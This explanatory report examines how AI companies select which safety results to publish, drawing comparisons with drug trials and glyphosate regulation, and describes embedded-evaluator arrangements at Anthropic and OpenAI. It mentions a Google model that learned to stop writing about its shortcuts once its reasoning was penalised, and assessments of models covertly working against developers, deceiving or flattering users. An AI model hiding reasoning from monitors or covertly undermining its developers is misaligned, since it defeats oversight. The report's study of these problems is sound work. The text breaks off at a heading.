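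Arena put the effect much lower, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. More votes do make each score more precise, so the winner's score owes less to luck, provided the votes used to pick it don't keep dominating its score. Arena also rejected a simulation by Singh and colleagues because its gain depends on how much they assumed the variants would differ, which is a fair criticism. Their paper also gives conflicting results for the simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

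Arena also argued that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best model. It often does, and part of a winning variant's lead may be real, but the score used to pick the winner also includes the luck that helped it win, so it overstates how good the variant is. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the cherry-picking. He pointed out that hiding scores also deprives the public of useful evidence about how well a company is building models. Arena did promise to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than ten variants at once.

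Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had models on the leaderboard. Arena's standing depends on people trusting its rankings. The count of private variants and the experiment with identical copies are the strongest evidence, because neither depends much on the authors' assumptions. They show that companies could choose which scores to publish and that doing so would have raised their published scores, but they don't show how many points Meta gained.

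A leaderboard can also mislead without any hidden testing. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on a different site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of those pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if each company had submitted only one model. When an assessment cites a narrow lead, that lead may be due to chance, whoever reported it.

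### When the result comes out and how the company describes it

The timing of a company's releases matters because public assessments have cut-off dates. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used evidence published before December 2025. If a company had released a good result in November and a bad one in January, only the good one would have been in that edition, and the next was a year away. This can happen without planning, since bad results tend to go through more checks and meetings before release. Corrections also arrive late. OpenAI revised five of its published figures for GPT-6 Astra after the launch, according to The Next Web, and many people had already seen the originals by then.

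A company that publishes a result still chooses what to compare it with. Suppose a new model gives flattering but wrong answers 6% of the time, and two older models do so 8% and 5% of the time. A company that mentions only the older model with the 8% rate can truthfully report an improvement. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page safety report on the model of that name, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Google of doing this. He says the report compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always scores better, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He welcomes the report's length but often can't tell what its scores mean. This is one reader's judgement, though anyone with the report can check it.

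Companies also describe the science of testing in ways that suit them. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) note that when California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive called the "nascency" of AI evaluations a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had used similar language with the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge argue that such framing steers regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not measure whether the framing has this effect, and evaluations were in fact immature, so the statements may have been both self-serving and right. Readers can still check whether a company is being inconsistent by presenting a test as good evidence that its product is safe while calling the same test too immature for a legal requirement.

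### What a reader can infer from silence

Companies can also withhold a result altogether. A reader who knows how often companies run a test can then work out what silence implies.

Suppose that half of all AI systems of some type are hazardous and that an accurate test exists. Companies publish every good result and hide every bad one. Outsiders can't see whether a particular company ran the test, but they know how often companies run it, and that this doesn't depend on whether the system is hazardous. For 100 such systems, the outcomes are:

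| | Companies test with probability 0.5 | Companies test with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, so the company is silent | 50 | 50 |
| Safe and tested, so the company publishes | 25 | 45 |
| Safe but untested, so the company is silent | 25 | 5 |
| All silent companies | 75 | 55 |
| Share of silent companies whose system is hazardous | 50/75 ≈ 0.67 | 50/55 ≈ 0.91 |

A company with a hazardous system is silent either way, because it has no result or a bad one. A company with a safe system is silent only if it didn't test. If q is the probability of testing, the chance of hazard given silence is therefore

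0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q)

This gives 2/3 for q = 0.5 and about 0.91 for q = 0.9. A writer who treats silence as uninformative would leave the chance at one half in both cases, which is too low.

If every company tests, q is 1 and silence proves that the system is hazardous, so hiding the result achieves nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that this holds much more generally. In a simple example, products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its score and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average product, worth 50, every seller above 50 will publish. The silent sellers now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 will publish too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing.

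In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, explained why companies nevertheless keep bad news to themselves. In his model, investors can't tell whether a manager has received any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. In the table, a company that admits to a bad result reveals for certain that its system is hazardous, whereas silence leaves the probability at 0.67, or at 0.91 when nearly every company tests. Silence is better for the company in both cases, but much less so in the second.

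The same happens with scores from 0 to 100. If half of all companies test, those that score below about 41 will stay silent. Out of 100 companies, the 50 untested ones would average 50, and about 21 tested ones would score below 41, with an average of about 21. These 71 companies without a published score average about 41 together, so a company that scores 41 looks equally good whether it publishes or not. When outsiders are more certain that a company has a result, only worse results are worth hiding. If 90% of companies test, the cut-off falls to about 24.

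Dye's model fits most AI risk testing, because companies decide privately which tests to run. It also fits the Foundation Model Transparency Index's finding that far more companies publish evaluations of capabilities than of risks. Outsiders assume that a developer has measured its model's capabilities, so not publishing those results would look odd, whereas a developer that publishes no risk results may have bad ones or may not have run the tests. The finding could be explained just as well by customers asking about capabilities.

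Silence is weaker evidence of a hazard when some companies have an innocent reason for it. Suppose 90% of companies test, but a fifth of those with good results withhold them on legal advice. Nine of the 45 safe, tested companies then join the silent group, which grows to 64. The chance of hazard in that group falls from 0.91 to 50/64, or 0.78. Companies with bad results therefore benefit whenever outsiders accept a weak legal excuse from any company.

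The inference can also be unfair. A company that never ran the test has an even chance of being safe, but readers who can't distinguish it from the others will put the chance at 9%. The model also assumes a perfect test and a known q, but an assessment body has neither. If a company doesn't reply, it would be wrong to print "91% likely to be hazardous" beside its name. The calculation is more useful for showing which missing fact would help most, which is often whether the company ran the test.

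### The reports about OpenAI's economists

News reports in late 2025 described what looked like this kind of withholding. *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (eWeek, 2025), which summarised reporting by WIRED, reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harm, such as job losses, and preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

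Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, another summary of the WIRED report, adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and is known for political damage control. It also notes that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, complained about publishing limits when he left in 2024. He said so many people reviewed the company's output from different angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Heavy review could reduce the amount of research published even if nobody intended to suppress a finding.

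OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covered "societal impacts or disruptions" as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". This can mean that OpenAI should help solve the problems it reports, or that it must hold back a finding until it has a solution to announce with it.

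The two articles count as one source because both depend on WIRED. Neither identifies a study that OpenAI held back. The accusation and the denial could both be true, since a team can publish more than before and still leave out its least welcome results.

OpenAI has since published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, into those that face automation risk, reorganisation, growth or little change. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelancers, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI has also launched a programme to fund outside economists, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*.

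Given these publications, it is hard to argue that OpenAI avoids the topic of job losses. But they don't show whether it withholds its worst findings, because outsiders don't know what else its economists have found. The same difficulty arises in Dye's model.

### Bad news that companies publish

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which on its own looks like a success. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because it had partly learned to stop writing about them.

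By publishing both numbers, Google gave other developers a specific warning about a method they might be using, and an assessment body could hardly have got that evidence elsewhere. Google could have published only the 61%, which would have been accurate, and few outsiders could have guessed what was missing.

OpenAI likewise chose a test that makes its product look worse. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant reports results on difficult conversations, which the company selected because its existing models handled them badly. The documentation explains that earlier tests had become too easy to measure progress, and warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. An assessment that omitted this warning would be unfair to OpenAI, so careless use of company data can also disadvantage the supplier.

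Both cases show that companies sometimes publish unflattering results, but they are weaker evidence that companies publish everything important. Google used its mistake as an argument for its existing policy of not normally penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's hard test leaves its next model plenty of room to improve. Such disclosures do a company relatively little harm and may earn it trust. A finding that forced it to withdraw a product or strengthened a lawsuit against it would do far more harm, so companies would probably be slower to publish it.

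A company can publish many unfavourable findings and still leave a distorted record. Suppose it has 60 favourable findings and 40 unfavourable ones, and it publishes all of the favourable ones and half of the unfavourable ones. Readers will see 20 unfavourable findings out of 80, or 25%, when the true share is 40%, and they may well think the company is being open. To detect the distortion, they would need a list of everything the company studied, which no AI developer publishes. In medicine, public trial registers have let researchers compare the trials companies started with what they reported.

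## What happened when medicine and chemical regulation relied on company studies

Studies funded by a company tend to favour its products, a pattern called the funding effect. Researchers have measured it best in medicine, because drug companies must tell regulators about trials they may never publish. Pesticide makers also supply most of the safety studies on their own products. Two public bodies reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate after one relied heavily on such studies and the other mostly left them out.

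### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, so the agency knows about trials that doctors never read about. Before each trial, the company files a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards, it submits the results and raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

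*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, against what medical journals had published about the same trials. The researchers searched databases and reference lists for each trial and asked the manufacturer about any they could not find.

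| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. In the 11 trials that the FDA judged unfavourable but the articles presented as positive, the main outcome named in the protocol had shown no significant benefit, and the article highlighted some other result. Nine of these articles left out the main outcome.

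Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The trials that reached the journals had an effect size of 0.37 by the FDA's own figures, so missing trials explain roughly 0.06 of the gap and the way articles reported results explains the other 0.04.

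The drugs still did better than placebo, so the journal articles exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The problem extends well beyond psychiatry. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found selective reporting in research on 40 medical conditions.

### Does the money cause the difference?

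The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

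The sponsored studies were no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random, and they were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). A reviewer who graded each study on its quality would therefore have missed the problem. Cochrane had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there, which makes the findings harder to apply to the risks of AI.

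A ratio like 1.27 doesn't prove that sponsors distort results, because companies might pay for trials of better drugs or compare their products with weak rivals. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that they do both, and removed these effects by comparing trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding.

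Across all the drugs, a product looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial. The patients, doses and trial lengths were similar regardless of who paid. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and she attributes most of it to companies' tendency to publish the trials that suited them. The size of that share is less certain, because estimating it requires strong assumptions about trials nobody has found.

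Company funding does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal research on cholesterol drugs, found that the studies without industry funding reported larger benefits. This may be because companies need accurate results to decide whether to pay for human trials, while academics need results they can publish. If that is right, an AI company's test results may deserve more trust when the company used them for its own decisions than when it prepared them for outsiders.

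### The Tamiflu dispute

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the flu drug oseltamivir, to prepare for a pandemic. Much of the evidence that the drug prevented complications came from a 2003 analysis of ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. Cochrane's reviewers accepted that analysis until 2009, when a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that nobody outside Roche could check most of its trials.

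According to *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors for the Prevention and Treatment of Seasonal Influenza*, flaws in the 2003 analysis led the reviewers to stop relying on journal articles and use only clinical study reports. These are long documents that companies write for regulators, with the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed results. Roche at first supplied only parts of its reports. It released the full set in 2013, after a public campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal BMJ.

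*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) then reviewed the reports of published and unpublished placebo-controlled trials, along with regulators' comments. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and did not reduce hospital admissions.

A later analysis, which Roche funded through an unrestricted grant, put the benefit at about one day. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* explains that this analysis also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed flu and found the benefit only in them. Cochrane's reviewers had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, which is the relevant group for a doctor who prescribes without waiting for a test. A scientist who wants to know whether the drug works against flu would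 look at the confirmed cases.

Access to the full reports thus shifted the argument from hidden data to method, which outsiders could follow. The reports still could not settle whether Tamiflu prevented serious complications, because Roche had never collected the evidence needed. Its trials were too small, mostly enrolled healthy adults, and measured how long symptoms lasted. In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) moved Tamiflu from its core list of essential medicines to a secondary list. According to *Modeling viral shedding and symptom outcomes in oseltamivir-treated experimental influenza infection*, a 2026 paper, questions about the drug's benefits are still unresolved.

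### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses the agency considered relevant. IARC relied mostly on public, peer-reviewed research. The EPA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned to get their products approved.

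Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests that the two agencies cited on whether glyphosate damages genes or chromosomes. One of the 95 company tests was positive (1%), compared with 89 of the 122 published ones (73%). Benbrook's detailed figures, regrouped here, show how much the choice of test contributed:

| Type of test | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
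|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 51 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Direct DNA damage | 2 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Micronuclei (a sign of chromosome damage) in live mammals | 29 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 27 | 19 |
| All | 95 | 1 | 122 | 89 |

More than half of the company tests were for mutations in bacteria, which glyphosate almost never causes. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Several manufacturers had each submitted their own, but Benbrook doubts that dozens of repeats added much beyond more negative results. More than half of the published tests were for direct DNA damage, which the companies hardly tested for. The choice of test explains much of the gap between company and published results, but not all of it. Even in the same kind of test, the micronucleus test on live mammals, 3% of company results were positive, compared with 50% of published ones.

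Since 2016 Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing over glyphosate and cancer, and his work for them covers these same tests. He disclosed this and stated that the lawyers had no role in the paper. His definition of a positive test also favours high counts of positives, because one significant response at any dose is enough. If a harmless substance has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of five doses, and the doses are independent, it has a 23% chance of at least one. Academics may also find positive results easier to publish. Neither his definition nor this possible publication bias explains why the companies found almost no positive results.

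#### The regulators' reply

Regulators prefer company studies partly because these follow set protocols and Good Laboratory Practice, rules for running and recording tests. The EPA also argued that the positive results in live animals came only at doses too high to be relevant to human health. It mainly assessed pure glyphosate in ordinary people's food. IARC also gave weight to studies of the weedkillers as sold, which contain other chemicals, and of people with much heavier exposure, such as farm workers.

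Company data clearly gave the regulators more complete evidence than IARC had. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017), which defends the EU's assessment, European officials had full company reports on cancer in rats and mice, while IARC had only summaries by other bodies, which covered fewer studies. In the fuller data, most findings were negative, and the positive ones were inconsistent and occurred only at very high doses.

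Critics reply that a test can be well documented and still be the wrong one. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a 2021 commentary that Benbrook co-wrote, criticizes regulators for giving little weight to sound academic studies that do not follow the laboratory rules.

A workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* concluded instead that the agencies disagreed mainly because they judged the animal studies differently. In some of these studies, tumours became more common as the dose rose, but no single dose group differed significantly from the undosed animals. The EPA and its European counterpart gave the lack of a significant difference in any one group as one reason to dismiss the trend, although the EPA's own guidelines accept either a significant trend or a significant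 difference in one group as enough to rule out chance. If the workshop is right, the agencies could have disagreed even if they had read the same files.

Published research is not always independent of companies either. In December 2025, a journal retracted a 25-year-old study that had found the weedkiller glyphosate safe, after researchers discovered that Monsanto, its manufacturer, had ghostwritten the study (Gorge News Center, *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review*, 2026).

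Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU agree with the EPA, according to National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026). The EPA's next assessment, due by the end of 2026, will cover the products as sold and exposure at work, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). Those are two of the gaps Benbrook criticised.

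### Registering trials before they start

A researcher registers a trial by describing it in a public database before the first patient joins. The entry names the treatments, the planned number of patients and the main outcome. Once the trial should have finished, anyone can check whether the results have appeared and whether the main outcome has changed.

The US government opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register many trials and post basic results.

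Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2008 study by examining 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs. The journals overstated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs.

Some selective reporting continued. Six negative trials were never published, and two failed trials of one drug appeared only in an article that got a positive result by pooling them and handling dropouts differently. The sample is also small, and lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting even without a register. Oostrom likewise found that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials, but could not fully separate the effect of registration from that of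 other changes in the period.

Enforcement of the duty to report trial results was weak. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and by Oostrom's count, results are reported for only a quarter of registered trials. A register still helps when a company does not report, because outsiders can see which results are missing.

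### Releasing full study reports

Registration shows that a trial exists, but a reviewer needs the full report to check what happened in it. The Tamiflu case helped persuade European officials to release such reports routinely. Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published reports that companies submit when they apply to sell new drugs, after removing personal data and some commercial secrets. Releasing the reports takes staff, and the agency suspended most of this work from 2018 to 2023, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam and then dealing with the pandemic.

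The Tamiflu review is good evidence that full reports can change a conclusion, but it is a single case. Access to the underlying data remains rare. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Only five made their data available without conditions, and the rest either set conditions or offered no access.

### The EU's rule on food-safety studies

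The glyphosate dispute led more than a million Europeans to sign a petition that called, among other things, for changes to how the EU approves pesticides. The EU responded with a law that took effect in March 2021. It covers products such as pesticides and food additives, and it works in four steps:

1. Before a study begins, the company notifies the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of its title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. A laboratory in the EU must file its own notice.
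2. When the company applies for approval, EFSA compares the studies in the application with those notices.
3. If the company failed to notify a study, or notified one and left it out, the application is invalid unless there is a good reason. The company can correct the fault and reapply, but EFSA then waits six months before starting its assessment.
4. EFSA publishes the studies, apart from confidential passages, and asks whether anyone knows of other relevant data.

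If a company starts ten studies and submits the seven with good results, EFSA can ask for the other three. The laboratory's notice makes it harder for the company to hide a study from the start. A six-month delay in reaching the market may also worry a company more than an uncollected fine.

The rule is too new for a before-and-after comparison like the one for antidepressants. It applies only to studies commissioned since March 2021, and a standard cancer study in rats takes two years, not counting the analysis. The company also still chooses and pays the laboratory, so it can still favour tests that rarely find harm.

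### Where the comparison with AI fails

Readers cannot correct an AI company's safety scores by subtracting the 32% from the antidepressant trials. That figure describes how well one class of drugs appeared to work in trials that closely resembled each other. Psychiatrists have long used standard scales to measure depression, whereas AI developers have few agreed protocols, and a model's score also depends on the harness. If a company hasn't specified a main outcome in advance, it is hard even to tell whether it has switched to a different one.

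Researchers may also have less time to study an AI model than a drug. Turner and colleagues published their first comparison in 2008, about 20 years after the FDA approved Prozac, when doctors were still prescribing it. An AI model may be out of use before even a much less thorough study is finished. However, an outsider with access to a model can repeat many tests in days and at low cost, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. The low cost also lets a company run far more tests than any drug maker runs trials, which makes AI evaluations harder to register.

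The most important difference is that drug companies must by law give the FDA their trial data before they can sell a drug, while AI companies can generally release a model without anyone's approval. Turner's team also needed freedom of information requests to get the FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs, and California does not allow such requests for the incident reports and risk summaries that AI developers send it.

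## Who should hold the data and on what terms

The FDA could show which antidepressant trials were missing from the journals because it already had the files, whether or not the results suited the manufacturers. No organisation holds AI companies' records on those terms. An assessment body needs the data to be held by an organisation that the companies will accept, often a trusted intermediary, and that organisation will work under an agreement that the companies helped to write.

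| Holder | What it can see | Who pays it | What it may publish | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment body | Whatever companies send | Governments or the UN | Whatever its confidentiality agreements allow | All of the data |
| AI security institute | Models before release, some internal results | Its government | What its agreements and its government allow | Access, unless a law compels it |
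| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, documents and staff, within an agreed scope | Often donors, with computing from the company | Its own findings, after redactions | Access, workspace, permission to interview staff |
| Industry association | What members share with each other | Its members | What members approve | Both data and money |
| Academic data centre | Datasets that the company has prepared | Universities, foundations, sometimes the company | Researchers' results, after a privacy check | A complete and accurate dataset |

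The assessment body is poorly suited to holding raw records because its writers live in many countries, use their own computers and may leave after one edition. It is better off holding only material it can publish and a note of who has the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, can quickly pass a warning about a new jailbreak between companies. But its members fund it and decide what it discloses, so it is badly placed to tell the public that one of them has a poor record.

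### What government institutes receive

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025), has similar access under its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In assessing what a model can do, both have a big advantage over a holder that receives only documents, because they can run their own tests instead of trusting a company's scores.

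The institutes publish some of what they learn. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which any assessment could cite. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly described trends across them. A writer can use it to say how fast capabilities are growing, but not to compare companies.

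The British institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, so one of its officials may know from a confidential test that a sentence in the draft is wrong but be unable to explain why. An agreement could at least let the institute tell the writers not to rely on a particular claim.

Governments have their own reasons to hold back results. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups worried about the US government's lack of openness, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. A result that ends up with an intelligence agency is unlikely to reach a UN panel whose selection the US government has criticised. Britain has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to attract investment, so its institute tests companies that the government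 is trying to attract.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model come too late, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on procedures that no test of the model reveals, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in it because it sells its services as an embedded assessor.

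In September 2026 executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic was the first to act, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

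Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms:

- Six METR employees get company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.
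- METR can question a redaction in public, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR has. Under its three-tier scheme, first-tier evaluators do a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights to the second and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, starts in the first tier. An assessment that cites an "independent evaluation" of Anthropic needs to state the evaluator's tier, since first-tier reports are published only if Anthropic approves them.

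METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It still depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, which it needs for both research and evaluations. Donations protect METR's income if a company dislikes a report, but the company could still decline to invite METR back.

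#### What redaction did to a real report

An earlier agreement between the same two organisations shows how much a redaction right can remove. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

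METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

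Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about a roadmap is a plausible safety reason, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. McCandlish added that this work was separate from the October arrangement, so it doesn't show how the newer, narrower redaction right will operate.

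Even so, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, which the public could not have learned from the company's own published documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A public assessment can cite these conclusions if it makes clear that they rest largely on METR's judgement of evidence that the public cannot see.

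### OpenAI's four assessors

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Each has its own subject and its own limits:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Interviews only with staff whom OpenAI approves |
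| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

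(Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and a model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. From early December, staff of this non-profit research lab have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw written reasoning, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

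OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models at all, even if the details are harmless. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay a major release, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee can therefore act on a bad result, but public assessments will get no information from Transluce about internal-only models, which are the hardest for them to study.

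Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information for feasibility, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is welcome but almost impossible to check, since Apollo won't see what OpenAI withholds.

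*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule on interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule prevents a misremembered remark from becoming a finding. It also lets OpenAI block publication of candid testimony, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

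OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", which may delay publication of an assessor's findings. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. There is less reason to delay a count of failed tests, and a few weeks' delay can push a result past a public assessment's cut-off date.

#### Is this what OpenAI promised?

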